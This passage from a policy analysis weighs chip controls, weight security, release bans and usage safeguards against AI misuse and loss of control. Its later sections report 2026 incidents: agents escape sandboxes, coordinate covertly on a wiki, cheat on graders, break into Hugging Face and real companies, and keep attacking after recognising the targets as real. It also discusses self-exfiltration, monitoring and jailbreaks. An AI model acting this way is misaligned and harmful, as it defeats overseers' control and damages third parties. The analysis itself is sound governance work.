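At first, only the owner of a very large cluster can train the model. Five years later, anyone with one server and enough time can train it, and no inspector could keep track of every server.

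The estimate of g is very uncertain, though. Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, they needed families of models that were trained the same way but differed in size. They had enough data on only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The three gave values for g of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. A second way of measuring progress gave 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

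This range is too wide to be of much use at its extremes. If g is 1, the requirement never falls and chip controls work forever. If g is 50, eight chips could train the model in under two minutes after five years, which is hard to believe. With more moderate values, the argument still holds but the timing changes. After the same five years, eight chips would need about four years to train the model if g is 3, and about six days if it is 9.

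The formula is also uncertain because Ho and colleagues measured general ability, and the computing power needed to train a model that can help with pathogens might fall at a different rate. The formula assumes that the terrorist knows the latest training methods, which companies may keep secret. On the other hand, it leaves out the falling price of chips, and a terrorist who can download a suitable model does not have to train one.

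Hendrycks and colleagues defend controls on chips by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. Toner can accept this figure, because more computing power makes a better model with any given year's methods, even though the next year's methods will need less to reach the same performance. The correlation shows that chips matter a great deal to anyone who wants the best model, which is a reason to aim the controls at the frontier.

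### The signatories' own clusters

Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. But she thinks they could realistically limit how many players can build the clusters that frontier models require, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a cluster needs a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Chip controls may therefore work better against the risks from frontier AI systems themselves than against misuse, even though preventing misuse is the usual argument for them.

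But the controls can reduce the danger from the systems themselves only if they also apply to the companies that are allowed to have the chips. In the regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a license establishes that the buyer is legitimate and that the chips are where they should be, and the buyer may then train whatever it likes on them. The American rule is likewise based on where a company has its headquarters, and it exempts American companies abroad from the new licenses. An American laboratory could train a system it did not understand on the largest cluster in the world without breaking either set of rules.

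Keeping chips from outsiders could still reduce the number of developers, and a chip registry would show how many chips each signatory has. Toner is pessimistic about location reporting and similar features as a defense against terrorists, but thinks they might help verify a US-China agreement on advanced AI after much more technical work. If the signatories ever agreed to cap their training runs, chips that cannot join a large cluster without permission would be one way to enforce the cap.

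Even so, chip controls at the frontier do not fully address the danger of losing control of AI systems. Suppose that an AI system becomes able to outwit its developers at some level of ability. The first system to reach that level will be a frontier system, and controls on large clusters could affect who builds it and how carefully. But after that, building a system at that level will get cheaper every year, as it does for any fixed capability. Unless someone finds a reliable way to control these systems in the meantime, chip controls will only postpone the problem.

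### Chips for an escaped AI system

An AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's data center still needs chips, but chip controls probably would not prevent a single copy from running. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on two ordinary eight-chip servers. The threshold in the American rule leaves room for more than forty such copies, and the rule applies only to customers tied to the listed countries. It would not cover an agent that posed as a small company from an unlisted country or paid a person to open the account.

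If the agent broke into a data center instead, the location checks would not detect it, because every chip would still be in the right building. Smaller systems might not need such chips at all. Anthropic has warned that AI models may soon be able to spread to household devices, which are not in any chip registry. Toner notes that a task that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

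Some controls would do more. Strict checks on cloud customers would make it harder for the agent to rent computing power under a false name. Periodic authorization could stop the agent, because an authority that knew which chips it was using could refuse to renew their permission to run. But identifying those chips would be difficult, and switching off every chip that needs authorization would also shut down hospitals, banks and the defenders' own AI.

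Chip controls would be most useful against an escaped system that tried to become more powerful. To train a better successor or run a million copies of itself, it would need a very large number of chips, and their owner would probably notice they were missing. Controls could therefore keep the harm from an escape from growing much worse. They would do nothing about a misaligned system that never escaped, because it would already have its developer's chips.

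### Resilience instead of denial

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, a government might do better to prepare for them. It would have what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and work on vaccines against whole families of viruses. Against cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power grids and build the best new models into defensive software. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch.

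*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further and rejects nonproliferation outright. They argue that keeping AI from spreading would take ever more intrusive surveillance and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it. In their view, nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to show that the benefits would outweigh these harms. They prefer measures that help under many different futures, such as better cybersecurity. Their argument is persuasive against permanent controls on ordinary computers, but weaker against a registry of the largest clusters, which would affect only a few dozen companies.

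The formula for falling costs also gives the length of the delay that controls cause. If controls reduce the computing power that a terrorist group can gather by a factor of r, the group has to wait ln r / ln g years longer before it can train the dangerous model. Each tenfold reduction adds about fifteen months if g is 6, about two years if g is 3, and about one year if g is 9. Fifteen months is long enough to stockpile masks, but probably not to develop a new kind of vaccine or rebuild the computer systems of a national power grid.

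So denial and resilience are less opposed than they appear. Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous abilities because they lengthen the buffer. She objects to nonproliferation only as a permanent answer, and she has found that many advocates of nonproliferation privately want much the same thing as she does. They expect AI to advance so fast that a delay of a year or two would matter greatly, and they worry about AI takeover at least as much as about terrorists. In her view, they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and they lose credibility by defending a permanent regime they do not want.

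Toner does not extend the argument for adaptation to AI takeover. People have long experience with technologies that give criminals more power, and have usually found ways to cope, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Adapting to a danger also requires surviving the first few encounters with it, and a society that has lost control of such a machine may not get a second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this because they doubt that AI will escape human control.

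For someone who does worry about takeover, this makes delay more valuable only if the controls slow the leading laboratories, because one of them will most likely build the first system capable of a takeover. Slowing them would give researchers longer to learn how to make AI systems safe before anyone built a dangerous one. Delaying a terrorist group by fifteen months gives hospitals and power companies time to prepare, but it gives safety researchers no extra time, because the controls have not slowed the leading laboratories.

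## Protecting model weights and limiting their release

Training a model takes thousands of chips, but an outsider who obtains the finished model can run it on as few as two servers. Information security, the second lever in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is meant to prevent this. A terrorist group could steal a dangerous model's weights, or download them if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer chose to make the weights public.

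### What the weights give an outsider

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter users' requests and the model's answers, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix weaknesses as they come to light, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

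Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. But AISI, which has no products to sell, also got past the refusals of another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task until testers asked again a few times.

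*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an example of what such a model can do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before they reach users. With about $1,000 of computing power, GLM-5.3 worked backward from the fixes to the flaws and built an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded.

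A thief may want to keep stolen model weights secret, while publication gives them to everyone at once. Publication also can't be undone. Police who recover stolen uranium take it away from the thief, but recovering a hard drive leaves open how many other copies exist, and deleting a download page doesn't affect the copies people have already made. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing it to a rival superpower's spies.

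### Defenses against thieves and against the model

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend many ordinary precautions. Companies would give access to the weights only to employees who need it, require more than a password to log in, and run programs to detect disloyal insiders. Governments would help companies vet job applicants, test their defenses by trying to break in, and warn them about hackers' methods. They wrote these recommendations with human thieves in mind, but some of the precautions would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the data center.

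A model doesn't automatically have access to its own weights. They are held in the memory of the chips that run it, while an AI agent usually enters commands on a separate computer. To copy itself out, the agent would have to find the files that hold its weights, gain permission to read them, send them through the company's network, and have machines ready elsewhere. The eleven models that copied themselves in Xudong Pan's experiments had access to their own files, which good weight security would prevent.

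| Measure | Effect on a human thief | Effect on a model copying itself |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks and insider-threat programs | Keep out or catch people with dangerous ties or motives | None directly, though fewer employees might be willing to help the model |
| Access to the weights only for those who need it | Leaves fewer accounts worth stealing | Strong if the company applies the rule to its AI agents; weak if an agent works with an engineer's permissions |
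| Extra login checks and screen locks | Stop someone who has a stolen password or walks past a desk | Small if the agent is already logged in |
| Isolated systems with no outside connection | Force the thief to enter the building or recruit someone inside | Strong, but a model that serves customers online can't be fully isolated |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the theft until someone notices | The same, because the limit applies to any sender |

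Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a trillion-weight model of 1,000 gigabytes in about 13 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes more than eleven days. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. A popular model needs a higher cap, because sending 400 bytes of text per second to each of ten thousand users takes four megabytes per second. At that rate, the weights could be sent out in about three days. A company can set a much tighter cap for an unreleased model that only its own staff are testing.

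Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies claim, truthfully or as a bluff, to have hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. A real backdoor might also let the developer disable an escaped copy of the model, if the developer could still reach it, but a bluff would not help in that case.

The greatest limit of weight security is that a misaligned system can do serious harm without its weights leaving the company that owns it. For example, an agent that writes a company's software, runs experiments and manages its servers could sabotage the company's safety research or start extra copies of itself on the company's own chips. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model left its test environment and broke into another organization's network, although nobody had stolen the model.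 To prevent such harm, the owner must limit what the agent may do and watch what it does.

### Theft by a less careful rival

Hendrycks and colleagues want security that stops terrorists and disloyal insiders, but they consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies as well. Security that strong could take years to build, they argue, and would drive away many of the people who build the models. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese citizens, and many of their colleagues would also have trouble getting security clearances. If companies dismissed all these researchers, many would take their skills abroad.

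The plan for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* also works better with imperfect security, because it relies on threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the plan largely requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for states to see and disrupt each other's projects. A laboratory with such security could lose its best model to a rival government.

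A rival that steals a model's weights has its own reasons to keep them from terrorists, so the theft may add little to the risk of terrorist misuse. It could do more to raise the risk of losing control of the model. The original developer may have spent months learning how the model misbehaves and building systems to monitor it, but the thief gets the weights without those systems or the people who understand the model. The thief would probably also retrain the model for its own purposes, which could weaken whatever made it accept correction.

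Suppose the developer has a one percent chance of losing control of the model and the thief has a ten percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the theft raises the chance of at least one loss of control from one percent to about eleven percent. Even if the developer cut its own risk to zero, the overall risk would still be ten percent.

Weight security against superpowers is worth more than *Superintelligence Strategy* allows if the leading developer is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead to make its systems safer. A rival only a few months behind would soon reach the same level without stealing the weights, but a careful developer could spend those months on safety. Security also has a drawback, since a rival that can steal a well-behaved model has less need to rush out a dangerous one of its own.

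Signatories could also agree on minimum standards for guarding weights, like those the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sets for civilian nuclear material. Once a government has stolen a model, the model is only as safe from terrorists as that government's computers. So even rivals that spy on one another would benefit if each guarded its models well against terrorists.

### A ban on releasing expert virologists

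Security measures can't keep a model secret if its developer chooses to publish it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to publish models above certain levels of ability. Their main example is a model with the skill of an expert virologist. Because pathogens spread by themselves, a single success by one group could start a pandemic, which would also reach the country that released the model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban on publication would be much easier to monitor than that convention, because a country can't hide a worldwide release the way it can hide a laboratory.

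Signatories would still have to test each model before release, because testing it afterward would be too late. They would also have to agree on what counts as expert skill. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some leading models without safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests. A developer could reply that answering questions about viruses is different from growing them in a laboratory.

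A threshold based on biology could also miss a model that is dangerous because it acts on its own. A developer might leave virology papers out of the training data and produce a model that knows little about pathogens but is excellent at breaking into computers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage cyberattacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions. A virology test would not detect either behavior.

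A threshold for loss of control would have to be based on different abilities, such as whether a model can, over long periods and without help, break into computers, earn money, rent chips, copy itself and avoid removal. These abilities are hard to test. When a model got stuck partway through one of AISI's simulated attacks, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Booz Allen also warns that the risk increasingly depends on the whole system, including the tools and software around a model. Weights that pass a test before release might fail it later because someone has built better tools for them, and by then nobody could recall them.

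### Keeping the means of deliberate release scarce

Limits on release directly address one form of loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single person could cause it by unleashing a capable agent without safeguards. Such an agent could steal cryptocurrency, copy itself to many data centers, and blackmail people who got in its way. ChaosGPT, an early agent that someone had instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but it showed that people will try to unleash such agents.

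A person with only an account could give a model the same instructions, if the instructions got past the safeguards. But the agent would depend on the company's servers for every decision, and the company could stop it by closing the account. An agent built on open weights can install a complete copy of itself wherever it finds suitable chips, and no company can switch off all the copies. Keeping the weights closed means that only the developer's own employees could start such a process, rather than anyone with a few servers.

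Those employees remain a weak point. Some people in the field believe AI systems should be free, and Hendrycks and colleagues quote Rich Sutton, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable". Holding this view is legal and doesn't mean that someone would leak a model. A background check designed to find ties to foreign governments would do little to identify employees who would act on it. Strict limits on access would help more because they apply regardless of motive.

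### How far open models trail closed ones

A ban on release would have little time to take effect. The best open models match the best closed ones within months, though estimates of the gap vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found an overall gap of 93 days on December 3, 2026, by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high as the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model by then was GLM-5.3. It scored 160, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the leaders had reached 171.

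Epoch AI has also measured the overall gap, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a second estimate for cybersecurity.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | The best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
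| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the closed model's release in June to the open weights in November |

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when the gap was measured. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later. GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when it came out in August, and Epoch AI measured the gap two months after that.

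The rest of the difference seems to depend on which skill is measured. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it was about two months behind closed models in overall ability but about five months behind on AISI's simulated attacks. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. General rankings may also overstate the ability of open models because they often include public tests that developers can practice on. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

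All these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The most capable systems, which pose the greatest risk of loss of control, may therefore be further ahead of open models than the table shows.

Even seven months is little time to negotiate a ban on release. After Chernobyl, governments took eight years to agree on rules for preventing nuclear accidents. If negotiators wait until a closed model has a dangerous ability, open models will probably have it before the talks end, so they would have to set the threshold for a ban in advance. Even then, the falling cost of training would eventually let others build a model with the same ability, so the ban would only delay the danger.

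### China's draft export controls

A ban without China would achieve little, because the most capable open models are Chinese. On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when models with restricted technology are run abroad, but not when foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

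China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and promise simplified licensing for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code, and that GLM-5.3 is already available to download. The exemption is realistic, since no government could retrieve copies people have already downloaded. But if companies could exempt future models just by publishing them, the controls would hardly restrict open release.

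China's government seems to want a say in future releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by an account affiliated with Chinese state television that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in a Straits Times opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is still allowing open models but making clear that it can stop them. Webster had argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), that China's leaders want both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

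Such a registration system could one day enforce an international ban, but for now it has other aims. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed prohibitions include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defense or key infrastructure. These categories protect China's secrets, and a model could fall outside both and still be very hard to control. The United States has not filled this gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

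### The case for openness

Open models have many harmless uses. AISI notes that a hospital or company can run one without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own needs, and rely on it not to change. Open models are also cheap to run, which benefits criminals as well. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run on a Claude model and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safety research is the best argument for openness when it comes to the danger from AI systems themselves. People with only an account can see what a model writes, but people with its weights can also examine and change its internal calculations and see how its behavior changes, which may help them detect deception. AISI says some of its own safety research needs such access. If only the developers have the weights, outsiders must largely trust them to find their own mistakes.

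Developers could instead let approved researchers study closed models on secure computers. This would protect the weights, but a company could turn away its harshest critics unless a government or independent body chose the researchers. Many studies can also use smaller or older models that are too weak to be dangerous, though these are less helpful for studying problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

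Releasing model weights also spreads power. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to nonproliferation, that it concentrates AI in a few companies, applies especially to a ban on open weights. If a single government or company controlled the best models, it could abuse them, and outsiders would have no comparable system to help them resist. Open weights reduce that danger but don't remove it, because a company with a hundred thousand chips can still run far more copies of a model than a university with sixteen.

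Supporters of openness also argue that everyone needs good models to protect themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

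The evidence from 2026 does not settle the dispute. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders, had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and caused little visible harm in the month or so after its release. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word. He expects expensive, difficult changes in how companies maintain software, but nothing close to collapse.

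But cybersecurity may be a poor guide to other dangers. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days, while developing a vaccine takes much longer. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues would share a technology freely if it helps defenders more, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. Nobody yet knows which side would have the advantage with agents that spread on their own.

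That uncertainty is a reason to delay releasing the weights of the few models that can act independently for long periods. Most open models would be unaffected. A developer that holds back its weights can still publish them a year later, after defenders have prepared and researchers have studied the model under secure conditions. The delay would reduce the chance that an outsider deploys a dangerous agent, but the developer could still run the same model during that year with any permissions it chose.

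## Safeguards on use, and the laboratory incidents of 2026

A company that keeps its weights closed usually still sells access to the model. The third lever in *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI security, therefore includes safeguards that limit what users can get from a model. These safeguards may also protect people from the model itself, depending on what each one does and where the company applies it. There is now some evidence on this, because in 2026 several models broke into outside computers while their developers or hired testers were running them.

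### How the safeguards work

Developers usually start with refusal training. They give the model many harmful requests and reward it for declining, until it also declines similar requests that were not in its training. Users can often get around this training with clever wording, so companies add filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes programs that read requests and the model's output in real time and block work such as writing malicious software.

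Some people have good reasons to ask for what the filters block. A bank's security team, for example, may need a working attack to test the bank's own network. An AI company can check who such customers are and give them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does for partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

Companies also watch for abuse and close accounts. This is how Anthropic caught the hackers behind the largely automated cyberattack it disclosed in 2025, a group with suspected links to the Chinese state. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) points out that no export rule caught them and argues that screening users by nationality would not have stopped them either.

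Finally, developers test a model before they release it. In a common test of hacking skill, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Testers usually switch the filters off to see what the model can do without them. The results help the company decide which safeguards the released model needs.

| Safeguard | Effect on a user who intends harm | Effect on a model that does harm unasked |
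|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline many harmful requests | Small if no one has made a harmful request |
| Identity checks | Keep dangerous abilities from unknown or suspicious users | None |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Can block a dangerous action, if the developer also runs them on its own agents |
| Monitoring | Reveals abuse, often after it has begun | The same, if it covers the developer's own use |
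| Tests of dangerous abilities | Show how much help the model could give | Show how much damage the model could do, but not whether it would |
| Power to withdraw the model | Cuts off every user at once | Stops the model, unless a copy is running elsewhere |

Identity checks address only misuse. The other safeguards could help at least somewhat against both misuse and the risks from AI systems themselves, but a company that designed them for customers may not apply them to its own staff and agents.

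### Ability and conduct

Tests of whether a model can help with weapons measure what it can do when asked, but testers studying misalignment need to know what it does on its own initiative. Capability tests are still relevant, since a model that can't break into a computer can't decide to do so by itself. However, a high score on a hacking test doesn't show whether the model will attack anyone without instructions.

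After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real company's systems during a test, Anthropic (2026) tested several models in a simulation of the same situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. A regulator could not predict that difference from the models' hacking ability alone.

Developers assess the two dangers separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of the model's alignment, alongside tests of how it handled forbidden requests. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* covered only harm from a model's own actions and left out cases in which people intend the harm.

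Tests of conduct are harder to design than tests of ability. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before its release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The 80 percent figure suggests that the behavior was common once the right situation arose, so the auditors seem to have missed it because they had never staged that situation, a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain. It is also unsure how far the new results apply outside the laboratory. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

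A rule against misuse can reasonably require tests and safeguards starting on the day of public release, because terrorists can't misuse a closed model until they can reach it. But by then the developer may have been running the model for months, in training, in tests and to write code on its own systems. Some research models are never released, so a rule that takes effect at release would never apply to them.

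### The American framework of 2026

The United States set up such an arrangement in 2026. An executive order of June 2 called for a "voluntary framework" for advanced AI models, but the government has not published the framework. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, calls it a secret licensing system in practice. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1, according to Khalid.

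The Center for American Progress also reports that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration had considered acting against these models, but American technology companies objected. Chinese models therefore face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. This is a strange outcome for a policy against misuse, because criminals can easily strip the safeguards from open models.

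The reviews' known purpose is to assess cyber risk, and The Next Web reported that they do this for certain closed models. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers also test for help with biological weapons or for what a model does without being asked. Members of Congress have demanded that the text be published, and several lawsuits seek to force its release.

A review of cyber risk would at least measure an ability that a misaligned model could use. But all the government's known interventions under this arrangement concerned releases. Within weeks of the order, a model that OpenAI never intended to release had broken into another company.

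### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for completing them. In May 2026, during a training run for experimental models, an agent was missing a file it needed for its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but they could now exchange messages through the store. By the end of May, some had also found a way onto the internet.

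OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked the package store offline, security staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the store, which unintentionally erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

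The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for the answers on outside websites and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have them. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

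The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but many kept going because they wrongly reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Others read the message board and declined to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert led to their discovery on July 19, eleven days after they had regained access to the internet. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI told it on July 20 where the attack had come from.

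OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it applies to customers' use. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Even so, tools the company already had would probably have helped.

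### Posts on a German wiki

An earlier episode became public only in September. Agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website about programming, to trade test answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) gives more than 15,000 edits over about two months. Both figures come from independent researchers. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

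The wiki's moderator began deleting the pages in June. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* quotes one agent's warning to the others that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically". Agents created backup pages to keep their exchange going. According to Nolan, the exchange stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out and shut the agents down.

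OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company said it had treated the matter as misalignment, for which the industry has no clear reporting standard, and not as a security breach. Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* reports that within days, researchers had found at least twelve more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

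### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into three real organizations. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

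In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognized that the company was real and continued the attack. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third case, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

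Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was a simulation. It withdrew this account on September 9, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The experimental model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

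Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. A wider search of 481 million records found no others of similar severity. The September correction matters for any treaty that would rely on companies' own reports, because the July account was incomplete and wrong about the cause even though Anthropic had volunteered it within days.

Government testers had trouble too. On August 4 the British AI Security Institute reported on a hacking test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

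The cases that Anthropic reported on October 9 were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins. Some of the cases arose outside tests, while Anthropic's staff were using Claude in their own work.

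### Which rules might have helped

Chip controls would have prevented none of these incidents, because the companies were entitled to their chips and no chips were diverted. Screening users would not have helped either, because the users were employees, contractors and a government institute, all of whom would pass any check. Khalid notes that neither of OpenAI's two incidents involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer.

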